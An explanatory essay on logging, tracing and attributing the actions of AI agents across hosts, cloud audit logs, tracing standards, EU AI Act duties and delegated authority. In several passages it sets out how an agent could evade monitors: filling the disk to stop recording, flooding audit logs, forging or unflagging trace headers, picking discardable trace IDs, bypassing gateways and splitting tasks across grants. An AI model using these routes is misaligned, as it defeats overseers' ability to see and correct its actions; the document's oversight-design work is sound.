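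In *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF*, Teleport warns that users can hide commands from a terminal recording by encoding them or by running scripts. It gives the example of a command that decodes a string of apparently random letters and passes the result to a shell, which then contacts a website. The recording shows only the letters, which a monitor model could probably decode. But no monitor could work out from the recording what a script on H1's disk did, because the script's text never crossed the terminal.

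Teleport addresses this by recording in the kernel with eBPF, as AgentSight does on the agent's own machine. This adds lists of the commands run, files opened and network connections made during the session. If `clean.sh` had itself uploaded the files to the storage service, the connection would appear in the list of network connections. But the list of opened files does not show which ones the script changed or how.

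### When the recorder fails

Recording can fail in the middle of a session, for example because the disk is full. A system fails open if it then lets the work continue unrecorded, and fails closed if it stops the work. Teleport's default for SSH sessions recorded on the destination server is "best effort", which turns off the recording and leaves the session running. In "strict" mode, the session ends immediately.

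The default seems a poor choice for agents, because an agent that can write files on H1 can probably fill the disk and so stop its own recording. It might well do this by accident, since cleaning a dataset can produce many temporary files.

Strict mode has a drawback too. If `clean.sh` overwrites files in place and the session ends after 200 of the 412, H1 is left with a half-cleaned dataset, and somebody has to work out which files were cleaned. Refusing the session before any work starts avoids this. The manual page *pam_loginuid(8)* describes an option that denies logins when the audit daemon, the program that writes audit records to disk, is not running. The option checks only at login, so if the daemon stops a minute later, the agent's session continues.

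Operators also have to choose when the recording leaves the machine. In Teleport's synchronous mode, the recorder sends each event to a central server as it happens and ends the session if it can't, so a brief network fault can end a long job. In asynchronous mode, it writes to the local disk and uploads the recording after the session. The session can then continue through a network outage, but someone on the machine has more opportunity to alter or delete the only copy, and no monitor elsewhere can read it until the session ends, which for an agent could be six hours after it connects. If the machine crashes mid-session, Teleport may need about 35 minutes after the machine comes back up to finish an abandoned upload.

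A recording can also be too damaged to use. HashiCorp's *Session recording recovery* explains that in Boundary, a similar product, a recording may be incomplete if the machine making it loses its connection. Boundary tries to repair such recordings at the next start and will not replay one that has verification errors.

### What a cloud audit log leaves out by default

When an agent calls a service's API, the overseer depends on the provider's audit log. An entry in CloudTrail, the audit log for Amazon Web Services (AWS), typically gives the operation, the service, the time, the identity whose credential the caller used, the address the call came from, and an error code if the call failed.

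According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, a log that a customer sets up records management events by default, but not data events. Management events are actions on resources, such as creating or deleting a storage bucket, while data events are actions inside a resource, such as reading or writing a stored file.

Suppose the dataset rebuild uses Amazon's S3 for storage, with the default settings. CloudTrail would not record the agent's upload of the cleaned files, the night job's reading of them, or any later download by a stranger. It would record the agent deleting the whole bucket, but not the agent deleting every file and leaving the empty bucket in place. The customer can turn on logging of these data events for an extra charge, and can restrict it to particular operations to save money. Turning it on after an incident does not recover the events that went unlogged.

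CloudTrail entries also arrive late. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delay of about five minutes after the call but does not guarantee it. In a forum thread, *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*, an expert replied that the delivery interval is the same for everyone and that customers cannot change it. If the customer's storage for the logs is unreachable, AWS keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days. Finding no entry two minutes after a suspected call is therefore almost no evidence that the call didn't happen. A monitor that reads CloudTrail can raise an alert soon after an upload, but it can't delay the upload until it has been checked.

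By default, AWS keeps a searchable history of the past 90 days of management events in each region, which customers cannot edit. To keep entries longer, a customer has to create a trail, which copies them to a storage bucket where they can stay as long as the customer likes. The entries in a log file are in no particular order, so a reader has to sort them by time and can't tell from their positions whether one is missing.

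One call can also cause others. In AWS's example, a request to CloudFormation, which builds systems from a template, can lead to calls to AWS's computing, database and disk services. CloudTrail records these calls too, and the `invokedby` field shows that an AWS service made them on the user's behalf.

### The identity on a scheduled job

A scheduler can replace the submitter's identity with another one, even when every component works as designed. Suppose Joe again logs in as 1814 one afternoon and switches to the application account, 1776. Joe adds a nightly task to that account's schedule and logs out. The audit system records Joe's commands during the session under 1814. At 2 a.m., `crond`, the standard Linux program for recurring tasks, starts the job. Linux-PAM's manual lists `crond` among the programs that should set a login user ID, so it opens a new session with the ID of the account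 that the job runs under, 1776. The night's entries don't contain 1814. Only the afternoon's entries link the job to Joe, and only if the machine was recording program starts when Joe edited the schedule.

H2's audit log has the same weakness for the batch job. It would list the assembly program under the shared service account, or under no login user ID if the scheduler does not set one. The scheduler's job table is more promising, since it usually holds the job number, the account that submitted the job, the account it ran under, and its start and end times. H0's transcript has the job number, so the overseer can use it to find the job's row in the table.

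That works if the agent submitted the job under its own account and the scheduler then switched to the shared one. If the agent submitted the job with the shared account's credential, both columns contain the shared account, and any of the teams that use it could have sent the job. An investigator can still follow the job number from H0 to H2, but one who starts on H2, with a damaged dataset and a row in the job table, has no equivalent way back to H0. The organisation can avoid this by letting only the scheduler use the shared account's credential.

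### Central collection or a query to each host

An overseer can have every machine send its logs to a central store as it writes them, or leave the logs in place and query a machine when a question comes up.

Queries use fewer resources and can reach more detail, but they only work if the machine still has the records. The Linux audit daemon is commonly set to keep five files of 8 MB each and then overwrite the oldest. If recording a program start takes about a kilobyte, those files can hold roughly 40,000 such records. A version of `clean.sh` that starts a hundred small programs for each of its 412 files would produce 41,200 records, enough to overwrite the record of the agent's own login. A query also fails if somebody has shut down or deleted the machine, and it may return false information if an intruder controls the machine.

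Central collection protects log entries that have already left H1 from anything that later happens there. AWS lets a customer gather logs from many accounts into one bucket, and individual accounts can see an organisation-wide trail but cannot change or delete it. AWS also documents a way to import events from outside its cloud, which could include H1's. Because the cost grows with volume, it is tempting to drop the most detailed records. A sensible division is to collect logins, program starts and job submissions centrally, since the overseer can use them to identify which machines to ask about, and to keep bulky file-level records on the hosts long enough to query them.

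In both arrangements, somebody has to reconcile the clocks. Suppose H0 starts its SSH client at 16:02:10 and the client exits at 16:02:50. H1 records the login at 16:01:42, apparently before the agent connected. It records `clean.sh` starting its last program at 16:02:20. The login must have happened after the client started, so H1's clock is at least 28 seconds behind H0's. The last program must have started before the client exited, so H1's clock is at most 30 seconds behind. The overseer can therefore correct H1's times to within two seconds. This works only if both records describe the same session, the clocks did not change during it, and the last program was not a detached one. For the night job on H2, the overseer has only one such limit, because no client on H0 was waiting for the job to end.

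The entries themselves also differ in form:

| Log | How it identifies the actor | How it writes the time | What groups related entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | Account numbers, including the login user ID | Seconds since the start of 1970 | A session ID that is meaningful only on that host |
| Teleport | A Teleport user name and the account on the server | Date and time in UTC | A session ID that also opens the recording |
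| CloudTrail | The full name of an AWS identity | Date and time in UTC | The credential, and `invokedby` for calls by AWS services |

The time column is easy to convert. The time 1322878406 in Red Hat's example audit entry is 02:13:26 UTC on 3 December 2011. The identities are harder because the overseer needs a table that matches each host's account numbers to people and agents as of the date of the event. If an administrator deletes account 1814 and later reassigns the number, an overseer using today's table will attribute Joe's old actions to the new person.

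### Who can demand another organisation's logs

The organisation in the example can read the CloudTrail log for its own AWS account, but not other customers' logs. If the agent had found a stranger's credentials and uploaded the files to the stranger's bucket, any log entries would be in the stranger's account. The overseer could ask for them, rely on a contract if there was one, or go to the police or a court.

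The EU's AI Act requires logging, but these duties do not apply yet, and they cover less than an overseer of agents might hope. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data other systems must record.

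*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop the system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

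The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device, though the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where the rules for that product protect people equally well. High-risk systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

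An agent that rebuilds datasets could become part of a high-risk system through the data it supplies, though running commands on servers does not by itself make it high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines treat a combination of AI systems as one system when each one's output influences decisions, for example when agents provide data to a decision-making system. An agent that regularly prepares data for a system that ranks job applicants might therefore fall under the logging duties. A single rebuild of an old dataset is a less clear case, and the guidelines are still a draft.

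Even for a high-risk system, the duty to keep logs covers only those that the AI system generates automatically and that its provider or deployer controls. The agent's transcript seems to fit that description. H1's audit log probably does not, because Linux generates it, and neither do the storage provider's internal records, probably, because the storage provider controls them. If the deployer's CloudTrail entries did count, the default 90-day history would be about half the required minimum.

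The EU AI Act gives public authorities the right to demand logs. Under Article 21, a national authority can obtain a provider's automatically generated logs by making a reasoned request, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises directly, copy their records and order them to retain data.

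A private overseer has no such right. The closest provision is Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to secure a supplier's logs. Most organisations that run agents will have to negotiate access themselves before anything goes wrong, and specify which events the other side records, how long it keeps the records and how quickly it hands them over.

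## Linking causes and effects across machines

An overseer who has logs from every machine still has to work out which entries belong together. Suppose the storage service's log shows the shared account deleting last year's dataset while the agent's night job and another team's were both running on H2. Both jobs match the time, account and network address in that log entry.

### Why timestamps cannot establish cause

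Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that does not depend on clocks. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if any of these holds:

- Both occur in the same process, and *a* comes first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other, even if their clock times differ. Suppose the agent submits its batch job at 16:10, and a colleague types a delete command on a laptop at 16:15. If no chain of messages led from the submission to the laptop in those five minutes, the two events are concurrent, and the submission can't have caused the command.

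The relation covers everything that *a* could have affected, which is usually far more than it did affect. The scheduler accepted the agent's job in the afternoon and started both night jobs later, so the submission happened before everything that either job did. The submission might have delayed the other team's job, for example. Lamport's relation can rule out the colleague's command as an effect of the submission, but it can't show which of the two night jobs resulted from it.

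Timestamps are even weaker evidence. Lamport described a way to number events consistently with the relation. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and sends the current value with every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. An event then always has a lower number than anything it could have affected, but a lower number doesn't show that one event could have affected another. The agent's submission might be number 12 and the colleague's command number 40 simply because the laptop had been busy.

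Ordinary clocks don't guarantee even the first property. For example, H1's clock was slow, so the agent's login had an earlier timestamp than the start of the SSH client that caused it. An overseer who trusted those times would have ruled out the true cause.

### Trace IDs, spans and parent links

Distributed tracing avoids this problem by attaching an identifier to a request and passing it along with the work that the request causes. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, described how Google did this. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who noticed that searches were slow often could not tell which service was responsible. One option was to infer the links statistically from the times of messages, which requires no changes to the programs but is less precise. Google instead tagged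 each record with three numbers:

- The *trace ID* is the same in every record that stems from one original request.
- The *span ID* identifies one timed operation, called a span, such as a call from one program to another.
- The *parent ID* is the span ID of the operation that led to this one. The first span in a trace has no parent.

Software can rebuild the whole tree of operations from these numbers without comparing clocks.

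The difficult part is context propagation, or passing the trace ID and the current span ID to the next step. Inside a program, Dapper stores them with the thread that handles the request and copies them to any work the thread postpones. Between programs, Google's standard library for remote calls sends them with each call. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few libraries, so instrumenting those libraries covered most programs. Developers had to pass the context by hand in only 73 of thousands of applications. An organisation whose agents write and run arbitrary scripts can't rely on a common library in this way.

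Google also controlled every machine involved. Three years earlier, *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues) had described a system for requests that pass between organisations. The request carries only identifiers and, optionally, the address of a report server. Each organisation stores its own detailed reports and decides who may read them. It can send the server a pointer to its reports and require readers to log in before opening them. With such a system, the overseer of the dataset rebuild could ask the storage provider about one identifier rather than about anything that happened around the time of the upload.

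### A traceparent header in the dataset rebuild

Many programs now create their spans with libraries from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. To pass context between web services, these libraries can use a format defined in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains the main standards for the web. The format puts the identifiers in an HTTP header:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

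| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | 16 random bytes, the same throughout the trace |
| Parent ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The sender's span, which becomes the parent of the receiver's span |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded this request; `00` means that it did not |

In the dataset rebuild, the header would work as follows when the agent uploads a cleaned file, provided that every program involved supports it:

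1. The harness receives the user's request, creates the trace ID and opens the first span.
2. The harness runs the upload command and gives it the context, for example in an environment variable (a named value that a process passes to the programs it starts). The command opens span `b7ad6b7169203331` and sends the file with the header above.
3. The storage service opens its own span, `00f067aa0ba902b7`, and records `b7ad6b7169203331` as the parent.
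4. The storage service asks a second service to copy the file to another region. It sends the same trace ID, but puts `00f067aa0ba902b7` in the third field. The copying service opens a span with that parent.

An overseer who collects the spans with this trace ID can start from the copy in the other region and follow the parent IDs back to the agent's upload command. H0's records would contain no sign of the copy.

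### Where the context is lost

The upload is the easiest case because it uses HTTP. W3C leaves other protocols to separate specifications, and SSH has no standard field for a trace header. The agent's SSH client can send the context as an environment variable, but OpenSSH's server accepts no variables from clients by default, so an administrator must allow it on H1. The programs that `clean.sh` starts would then inherit the variable, unless the script runs them through `sudo`, which normally clears most variables.

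The harness can avoid the server setting by writing the value into the command itself, as in `TRACEPARENT=00-0af7… ./clean.sh`. H1's SSH server passes the whole line to a shell as an argument, so if H1 records program starts, its audit entry for that shell will contain the trace ID. The same entry contains the audit session ID, which the other programs in the session share, so the overseer can connect the trace to everything that `clean.sh` started, even if none of those programs supports tracing.

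The batch job raises a different problem, because the scheduler starts it about ten hours after the agent submits it. The delay does no harm if the context is stored with the job. Fonseca and colleagues note that their identifiers survive in email, where servers hold messages and forward them later. The agent could put the `traceparent` value in the job description, and the program on H2 could name the submission as its parent. If that program also sent the context with each storage request, and the storage service recorded it, the overseer could tell which of the two night jobs deleted last year's dataset, but not on whose authority the agent had acted.

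A single parent is not enough when several requests merge. Suppose the scheduler combines the agent's rebuild with another team's into one run. Sigelman and colleagues found that when a program handled several traced requests as a batch, only one of them appeared responsible for the work. Fonseca and colleagues could not represent merged requests naturally either, because their system also assumed a tree. OpenTelemetry offers span links for merged requests. A link refers from one span to another, possibly in a different trace, and a span can have many links. The combined run could start its own trace and link to both submissions. The overseer would then know that both requests contributed to the run, but the links alone wouldn't show which one led to a particular deletion.

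A program without tracing support drops the context. If `clean.sh` uploads the files itself with a command-line tool, the request reaches the storage service without a trace header. Under W3C's processing model, the service then creates a new trace ID. The overseer now has two traces that both look complete. The agent's trace ends at the script, and the storage service's trace begins with a span that has no parent. Sigelman and colleagues estimated that nearly every production process at Google supported tracing, but they could not give an exact share because Dapper could not detect processes that generated no trace data.

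A receiving organisation may also start a new trace on purpose. W3C allows this because a shared trace ID lets the receiver connect separate requests from the same sender, which can be a privacy risk. However, it asks tracing vendors to keep these restarts to a minimum. The overseer can still recover the link if the receiver records the incoming trace ID next to the new one. This takes the receiver very little work, so it seems reasonable to request in a contract.

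### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A monitor that searches traces from many programs needs those programs to describe the same operation in the same way. OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and their properties. Its conventions for generative AI include spans for invoking an agent (`invoke_agent`) and running a tool (`execute_tool`). According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Version 1.41 divided agent invocations into "client", for an agent that runs as a separate service, and "internal", for one that runs in the same process. An overseer can use this distinction to find where one agent hands work to another outside its own process.

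These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that this repository had no official release by 21 August.

Programs also differ in which version of OpenTelemetry's naming conventions they follow. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose tracing code uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep its default output unchanged and let users opt in to newer versions. Version 1.37 renamed the property that identifies the model provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A monitor that searches only for the new name will miss every span from a program that still uses the old one, even though the spans are intact.

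### Trace context in the Model Context Protocol

MCP messages can travel over HTTP or over a local process's standard input and output, which have no headers. Trace context therefore goes in a metadata field of the message, `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in that field. The last two hold additional data from tracing tools and applications. Any of these values included in a message must follow W3C's formats, but the specification does not require clients to send them.

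Several MCP libraries already passed trace context this way. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, documenting the convention prevents libraries from using different names, such as `traceparent` and `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would break the trace between them. The announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the intended result as a single tree of spans running from the application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls.

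Another change in the same specification makes trace context more important. Servers must now treat every request independently and must not assume that requests on one connection belong to one conversation, so a server's operator can't reliably group an agent's calls by connection. If the agent sends no trace ID or other explicit identifier, the operator may have to rely on the credential and the time of each call.

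A library can support tracing without anyone collecting the traces. Kludex (2026) submitted a change to MCP's Python library that sends the trace context and creates spans on both sides of a call, but it records those spans only after the user has set up OpenTelemetry. The official Ruby library passes the three values to the tool's code unchanged, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. According to Wong and Chen, users of the tracing product W&B Weave can observe the client's and the server's operations separately, but can't follow a call from end to end unless the context passes between the two sides.

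### Why sampling fails for oversight

The first production version of Dapper kept an average of one trace in 1,024. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request on a web search cluster, the average response time rose by 16.3%. When they traced one request in 16, it rose by 2.1%, within the measurement error of 2.5%. They argued that a busy service loses little by sampling, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. If a fault slows 1% of a million searches, a sample of one in 1,024 will contain about ten of the slow ones, enough for an engineer to find the cause.

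An agent may take a harmful action only once. If the storage service keeps one trace in 1,024, it has a 99.9% chance of losing the trace of a single deletion. The agent would have to repeat the action about 710 times, in separate traces, for the overseer to have an even chance of finding at least one example, and about 3,070 times for a 95% chance.

The agent's side doesn't need sampling, so H0 can keep every span. Creating and closing a span took Dapper about 0.2 microseconds, and each stored span took up 426 bytes on average. An agent that made 10,000 tool calls in a day would produce about 4 MB of span data. Its calls also take far longer than the operations inside a search engine, so tracing them would add negligible delay.

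Trace sampling can miss the agent's actions at the storage service, where its few requests arrive among millions from other customers. Google was replacing its fixed sampling rate with a target number of traces per second, which would capture a larger share of requests on quiet services but a smaller share on busy ones. Other services wait until a request has finished and keep its trace if the request was slow or failed, so they would not keep the trace of a deletion that succeeds in 50 milliseconds.

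The sender can set the flag at the end of the `traceparent` header to encourage recording, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation. A service may ignore it because the caller could be abusive or faulty, or because the service is too busy. W3C suggests that services could treat authenticated callers differently, so a provider could agree to record every flagged request from the accounts a customer's agents use.

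An agent that writes its own headers could also use these rules to avoid being recorded. It could set the flag to `00`, and a service that respected the flag would probably not keep the request. It could also choose a trace ID that the system would discard. To limit storage, Dapper converts each trace ID to a number between 0 and 1 and discards the whole trace if the number is above a threshold. An agent that knew the conversion and the threshold could generate IDs until one exceeded the threshold. If the system discarded half of all traces, this would take two attempts on average. The overseer should therefore have a component outside the agent's control create the trace ID and set the flag.

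### What a complete trace can leave out

Even if every program passes the context and every service keeps every span, the trace can still be wrong, because nothing in the header proves who sent it. A trace ID is too long to guess, but every service the agent calls receives it and could reuse it. If a faulty program on another team's server kept reusing the header from an old upload by the agent, the overseer would see that program's deletions listed under the agent's work. W3C warns that an attacker can forge matching trace IDs and make monitoring data unusable.

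An agent could also send a harmful request with a fresh trace ID. The request would then appear in a separate trace, and the trace of the dataset rebuild would look complete without it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a field for the client program's name and version, but this doesn't solve the problem because the sender fills it in and the protocol doesn't verify it. The MCP specification therefore advises against relying on the field for security decisions.

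A gateway, which the agent's outgoing calls pass through, can replace whatever header the agent wrote with one that belongs to the current session. This protects the link for calls that go through the gateway, but not for a request that `clean.sh` sends directly from H1.

Parent IDs reveal a missing span only if one of its children was recorded. If the storage service's span disappears, the copying service's span still lists it as the parent, so the overseer knows that it existed. If the copying service's span disappears, the trace ends one step earlier. Fonseca and colleagues crashed an intermediate machine and located the failure from the point where the reports stopped. They also warn that lost reports can look like a failure when none occurred. For an overseer, the more worrying mistake is to assume that the work ended where the trace did.

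A span also contains only what a programmer chose to record. For privacy, Dapper recorded the name of each remote operation but not the data sent with it, so a span for a deletion would not identify the dataset unless a developer had added that detail. A span in `clean.sh` that lists 412 cleaned files could be wrong, just as the line the script prints could be.

An operating-system record of what happened to the files would be independent of the script, but it usually contains no trace ID. Sigelman and colleagues found it difficult to link output from Google's kernel activity recording tools to traces in a general way. On H1, the trace ID in the SSH command line would link the record to the trace for one session, if the audit rules cover both program starts and file deletions.

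## Attributing actions to delegated authority

With a complete trace, the overseer can establish that the agent's night job, not the other team's, deleted last year's dataset. Who authorised the deletion is a separate question. The user asked for a rebuild and may not have mentioned the old version. An administrator gave the shared account permission to delete files, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. The agent wrote the job description. Attribution depends on these facts, which a trace contains only if someone adds them.

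### Authority and cause

A delegation is a lasting grant of authority from a principal to an agent, and the agent may pass on part of that authority. The user's request for a rebuild is one such grant. It covers the SSH session, the uploads and the night job, even if the overseer receives them as three unconnected traces.

A single trace can also contain actions taken under several grants. In the tracing example, the agent's upload and the storage service's copy of the file to another region share a trace ID. But if the storage administrator set up the copying as a standing rule, the service made the copy on the administrator's authority. An overseer who attributed the whole trace to the user would hold the user responsible for a copy they may not have known about.

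*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) represents causation and authority in separate graphs. An execution graph links each event to the events it caused. An authority graph links each grant of authority to any further grants that an agent created from it, for example for a subagent. A relation called R_auth assigns each event to the grant under which it took place. Traces supply the execution graph, but ordinary logs supply neither the authority graph nor R_auth.

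*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a typical case. Agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside API, and the API returns sensitive data. The audit log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while running. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain.

### Why ordinary records do not identify the grant

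Mishra and Sharad prove that, in general, no analysis of ordinary records can recover R_auth. The proof needs five premises:

1. The overseer has records of at least two events.
2. Each record has attributes such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
3. The overseer may also know which events caused which, for example from a trace.
4. Two grants were in force, and each event took place under one of them.
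5. Neither the attributes nor the causal links encode which grant that was.

We can assign any group containing some, but not all, of the events to grant 1 and the rest to grant 2. Choosing a different group for grant 1 gives a different assignment, but by the fifth premise the records would be identical in both cases.

Mishra and Sharad represent recording as a function F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr), where E is the set of events, R_causal the causal links, attr the attributes and D the set of grants. Inputs that differ only in R_auth produce the same output, so nobody can tell from the output which R_auth is correct.

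The paper's example has six events in two traces, all by one agent with two overlapping grants and access to a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a wiki (Confluence). One assignment gives grant 1 every event in trace A, and the other gives it every event in Drive. As printed, these assignments are the same, because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A. The general proof doesn't depend on the example. The last column below repairs the example by replacing the assignment by tool with one that gives grant 1 events from both traces.

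| Event | Action | Trace | Grant, if each trace is one grant | Grant, if tasks cut across traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read file r1 in Drive | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Read channel r2 in Slack | B | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Read file r3 in Drive | A | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Read page r4 in Confluence | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Post message r5 in Slack | B | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Write file r6 in Drive | A | 1 | 2 |

Both columns describe a plausible pair of tasks. If the Slack message leaked something from file r1, the overseer would want to know whether one grant covered both reading the file and posting the message. No single grant covered both in the first column, but grant 1 did in the second. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to assign the events so that each grant has at least one, and the records are consistent with all of them.

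The proof depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, which real records don't always satisfy. For example, if each grant has its own credential, the credential in the log identifies the grant. If the overseer knows that grant 2 did not permit posting in Slack, and that Slack enforced this, event 5 must belong to grant 1, which leaves 31 assignments. The result is also about certainty, so it doesn't show how often a well-informed guess would be wrong. An investigator who compared the message with the files could probably do much better than chance.

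H0's transcript is another exception, because it normally begins with the user's request. The premise is much more realistic for H1, H2 and the storage service, whose logs contain an account, an action and a time.

### Why a session ID is not enough

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why putting a session ID or task ID in every record fails to tie actions to the grant that authorized them. Agents that cooperate on different systems start separate sessions, which spreads one grant over several IDs. Retries do the same. If the night job failed and the agent resubmitted it the next morning, the rebuild would have at least two session IDs. Finally, a session ID has no parent, so it can't show that a subagent's authority came from the main agent's.

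A `delegation_id` field in the trace data would carry a value from one system to the next, but someone would still have to decide who may create the value, how to check that it belongs to the caller, and how to link a subagent's value to the main agent's. Without such rules, a missing field might mean that nobody delegated the action or that a program failed to pass the value on.

### Grant identifiers from a gateway

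Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway record the grant when the action happens. The gateway creates an identifier for each grant and ties it to the time of issue and to a principal whose identity it has checked. It treats any label that the agent supplies as an untrusted hint. When an agent passes on part of its authority, the gateway creates a new identifier linked to the parent, so an overseer can look up everything done under a grant and its descendants.

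The gateway also translates each tool's operations into a shared vocabulary with four basic verbs (read, write, share and invoke) and optional details such as how sensitive a file is. If the gateway can't determine the grant for a call, it still records the call and marks the grant "unknown".

For the dataset rebuild, with gateways on both H0 and H2, the records might look like this:

| Action | Grant | Parent | Verb |
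|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `clean.sh` on H1 | G1 | none | invoke |
| The agent uploads the cleaned files | G1 | none | write |
| The agent submits the night job | G1 | none | invoke |
| The night job deletes last year's dataset | G2 | G1 | delete |
| Another program on H2 reads the dataset | unknown | unknown | read |

The overseer could find the deletion by searching for G1 and its descendants, without comparing times or accounts. The verb in the fourth row is an optional addition to the four basic verbs. Without it, a deployment would probably have to record the deletion as a write, like thousands of harmless writes, so an overseer of agents should require that verb.

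Because the gateway creates the identifiers, an agent can't simply borrow one from another user's task. Someone could still split a suspicious task across several grants so that no single grant would look alarming. For example, ten grants could each read one confidential document and an eleventh could share the contents. Mishra and Sharad address this by grouping the records by principal, since all eleven grants lead back to the same person.

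The overhead looks modest. In a small test deployment, the extra fields raised the size of a record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overheads at production scale. By their count, the steps an analyst needs to write a query, such as joining two logs or matching user names, fall from between 6 and 14 to between 1 and 3.

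### How badly guesswork does in simulation

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how well an overseer could work without these identifiers. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, agents create other agents and pass authority to them. In the third, an agent tries things, fails and retries. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace ID, depending on the tool.

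They compared three ways of reconstructing which events belonged to which grant:

- The trace-only method groups events by trace ID. Where there is none, it uses a session or task ID, or leaves the event on its own.
- The time-window method groups events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other. The results are for whichever window did best on each workflow.
- The hybrid method starts with traces and sessions, then merges groups that are close in time and share a user, agent instance and tool. Mishra and Sharad consider it close to current practice in security teams.

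*Ambiguity* is the number of ways the events could be divided into grants consistently with the records, so 1 is ideal. *Recall* is the share of a grant's events that the method puts in the right group. *Divergence* is the number of causally unconnected pieces in a grant. Each method's cell below gives median ambiguity, then median recall, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets.

| Workflow | Median divergence | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
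|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 35 | 1; 0.06 (0.03) | 169; 1 (0.79) | 1,543; 1 (1) |
| Cooperating agents | 1 | 1; 1 (0.50) | 10,856; 1 (1) | 107,718; 1 (1) |
| Trial and error | 55 | 1; 0.04 (0.03) | 130; 1 (0.68) | 1,107; 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The accompanying text instead attributes 10,856 to the trace-only method and 0.79 to the hybrid. The table is more plausible, at least for the 10,856, because each grant in that workflow typically formed one connected trace, which makes grouping by trace easy.

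The trace-only method can give an unambiguous answer that is badly wrong. On parallel reads, it produced a single grouping that recovered only 6% of a typical grant's events. Such low recovery is unsurprising when a grant's events are split into 35 unconnected pieces, each containing about 3% of them on average.

The hybrid's perfect recall is weak evidence of accurate attribution, because recall doesn't penalise a method for including events that belong to someone else. A method that put every event into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad report no measure of wrongly included events, so the simulation doesn't establish how often a security team would attribute events to the wrong grant. The very high ambiguity suggests this could happen often.

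With the gateway's identifiers, ambiguity and recall are both 1 by construction, but only for the events the gateway covers. The simulation sent 80% of tool calls through the gateway and gave calls a 5% chance of bypassing it. If each call independently has an 80% chance of coverage, the gateway will fully record a 20-event grant, the smallest in the simulation, only about 1% of the time.

The gateway doesn't record actions that bypass it. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing its records with a list of the tools the agent is supposed to use, because a tool with no events may be a sign of evasion. That wouldn't help if the agent uploaded 411 files through the gateway and `clean.sh` sent the last one directly from H1. The storage tool would still have events, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the missing upload. Ruling this out requires blocking every other route from H1 to the service, which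 the gateway design leaves to the operator.

### Credentials that carry the chain

The storage provider has to check a credential on every request, even if it doesn't install the overseer's gateway. If the credential identifies everyone in the delegation chain, the provider can log them all.

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf. An authorization server gives the program an access token, which often contains a signed set of statements called claims. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can swap one token for another that suits the next service in a chain.

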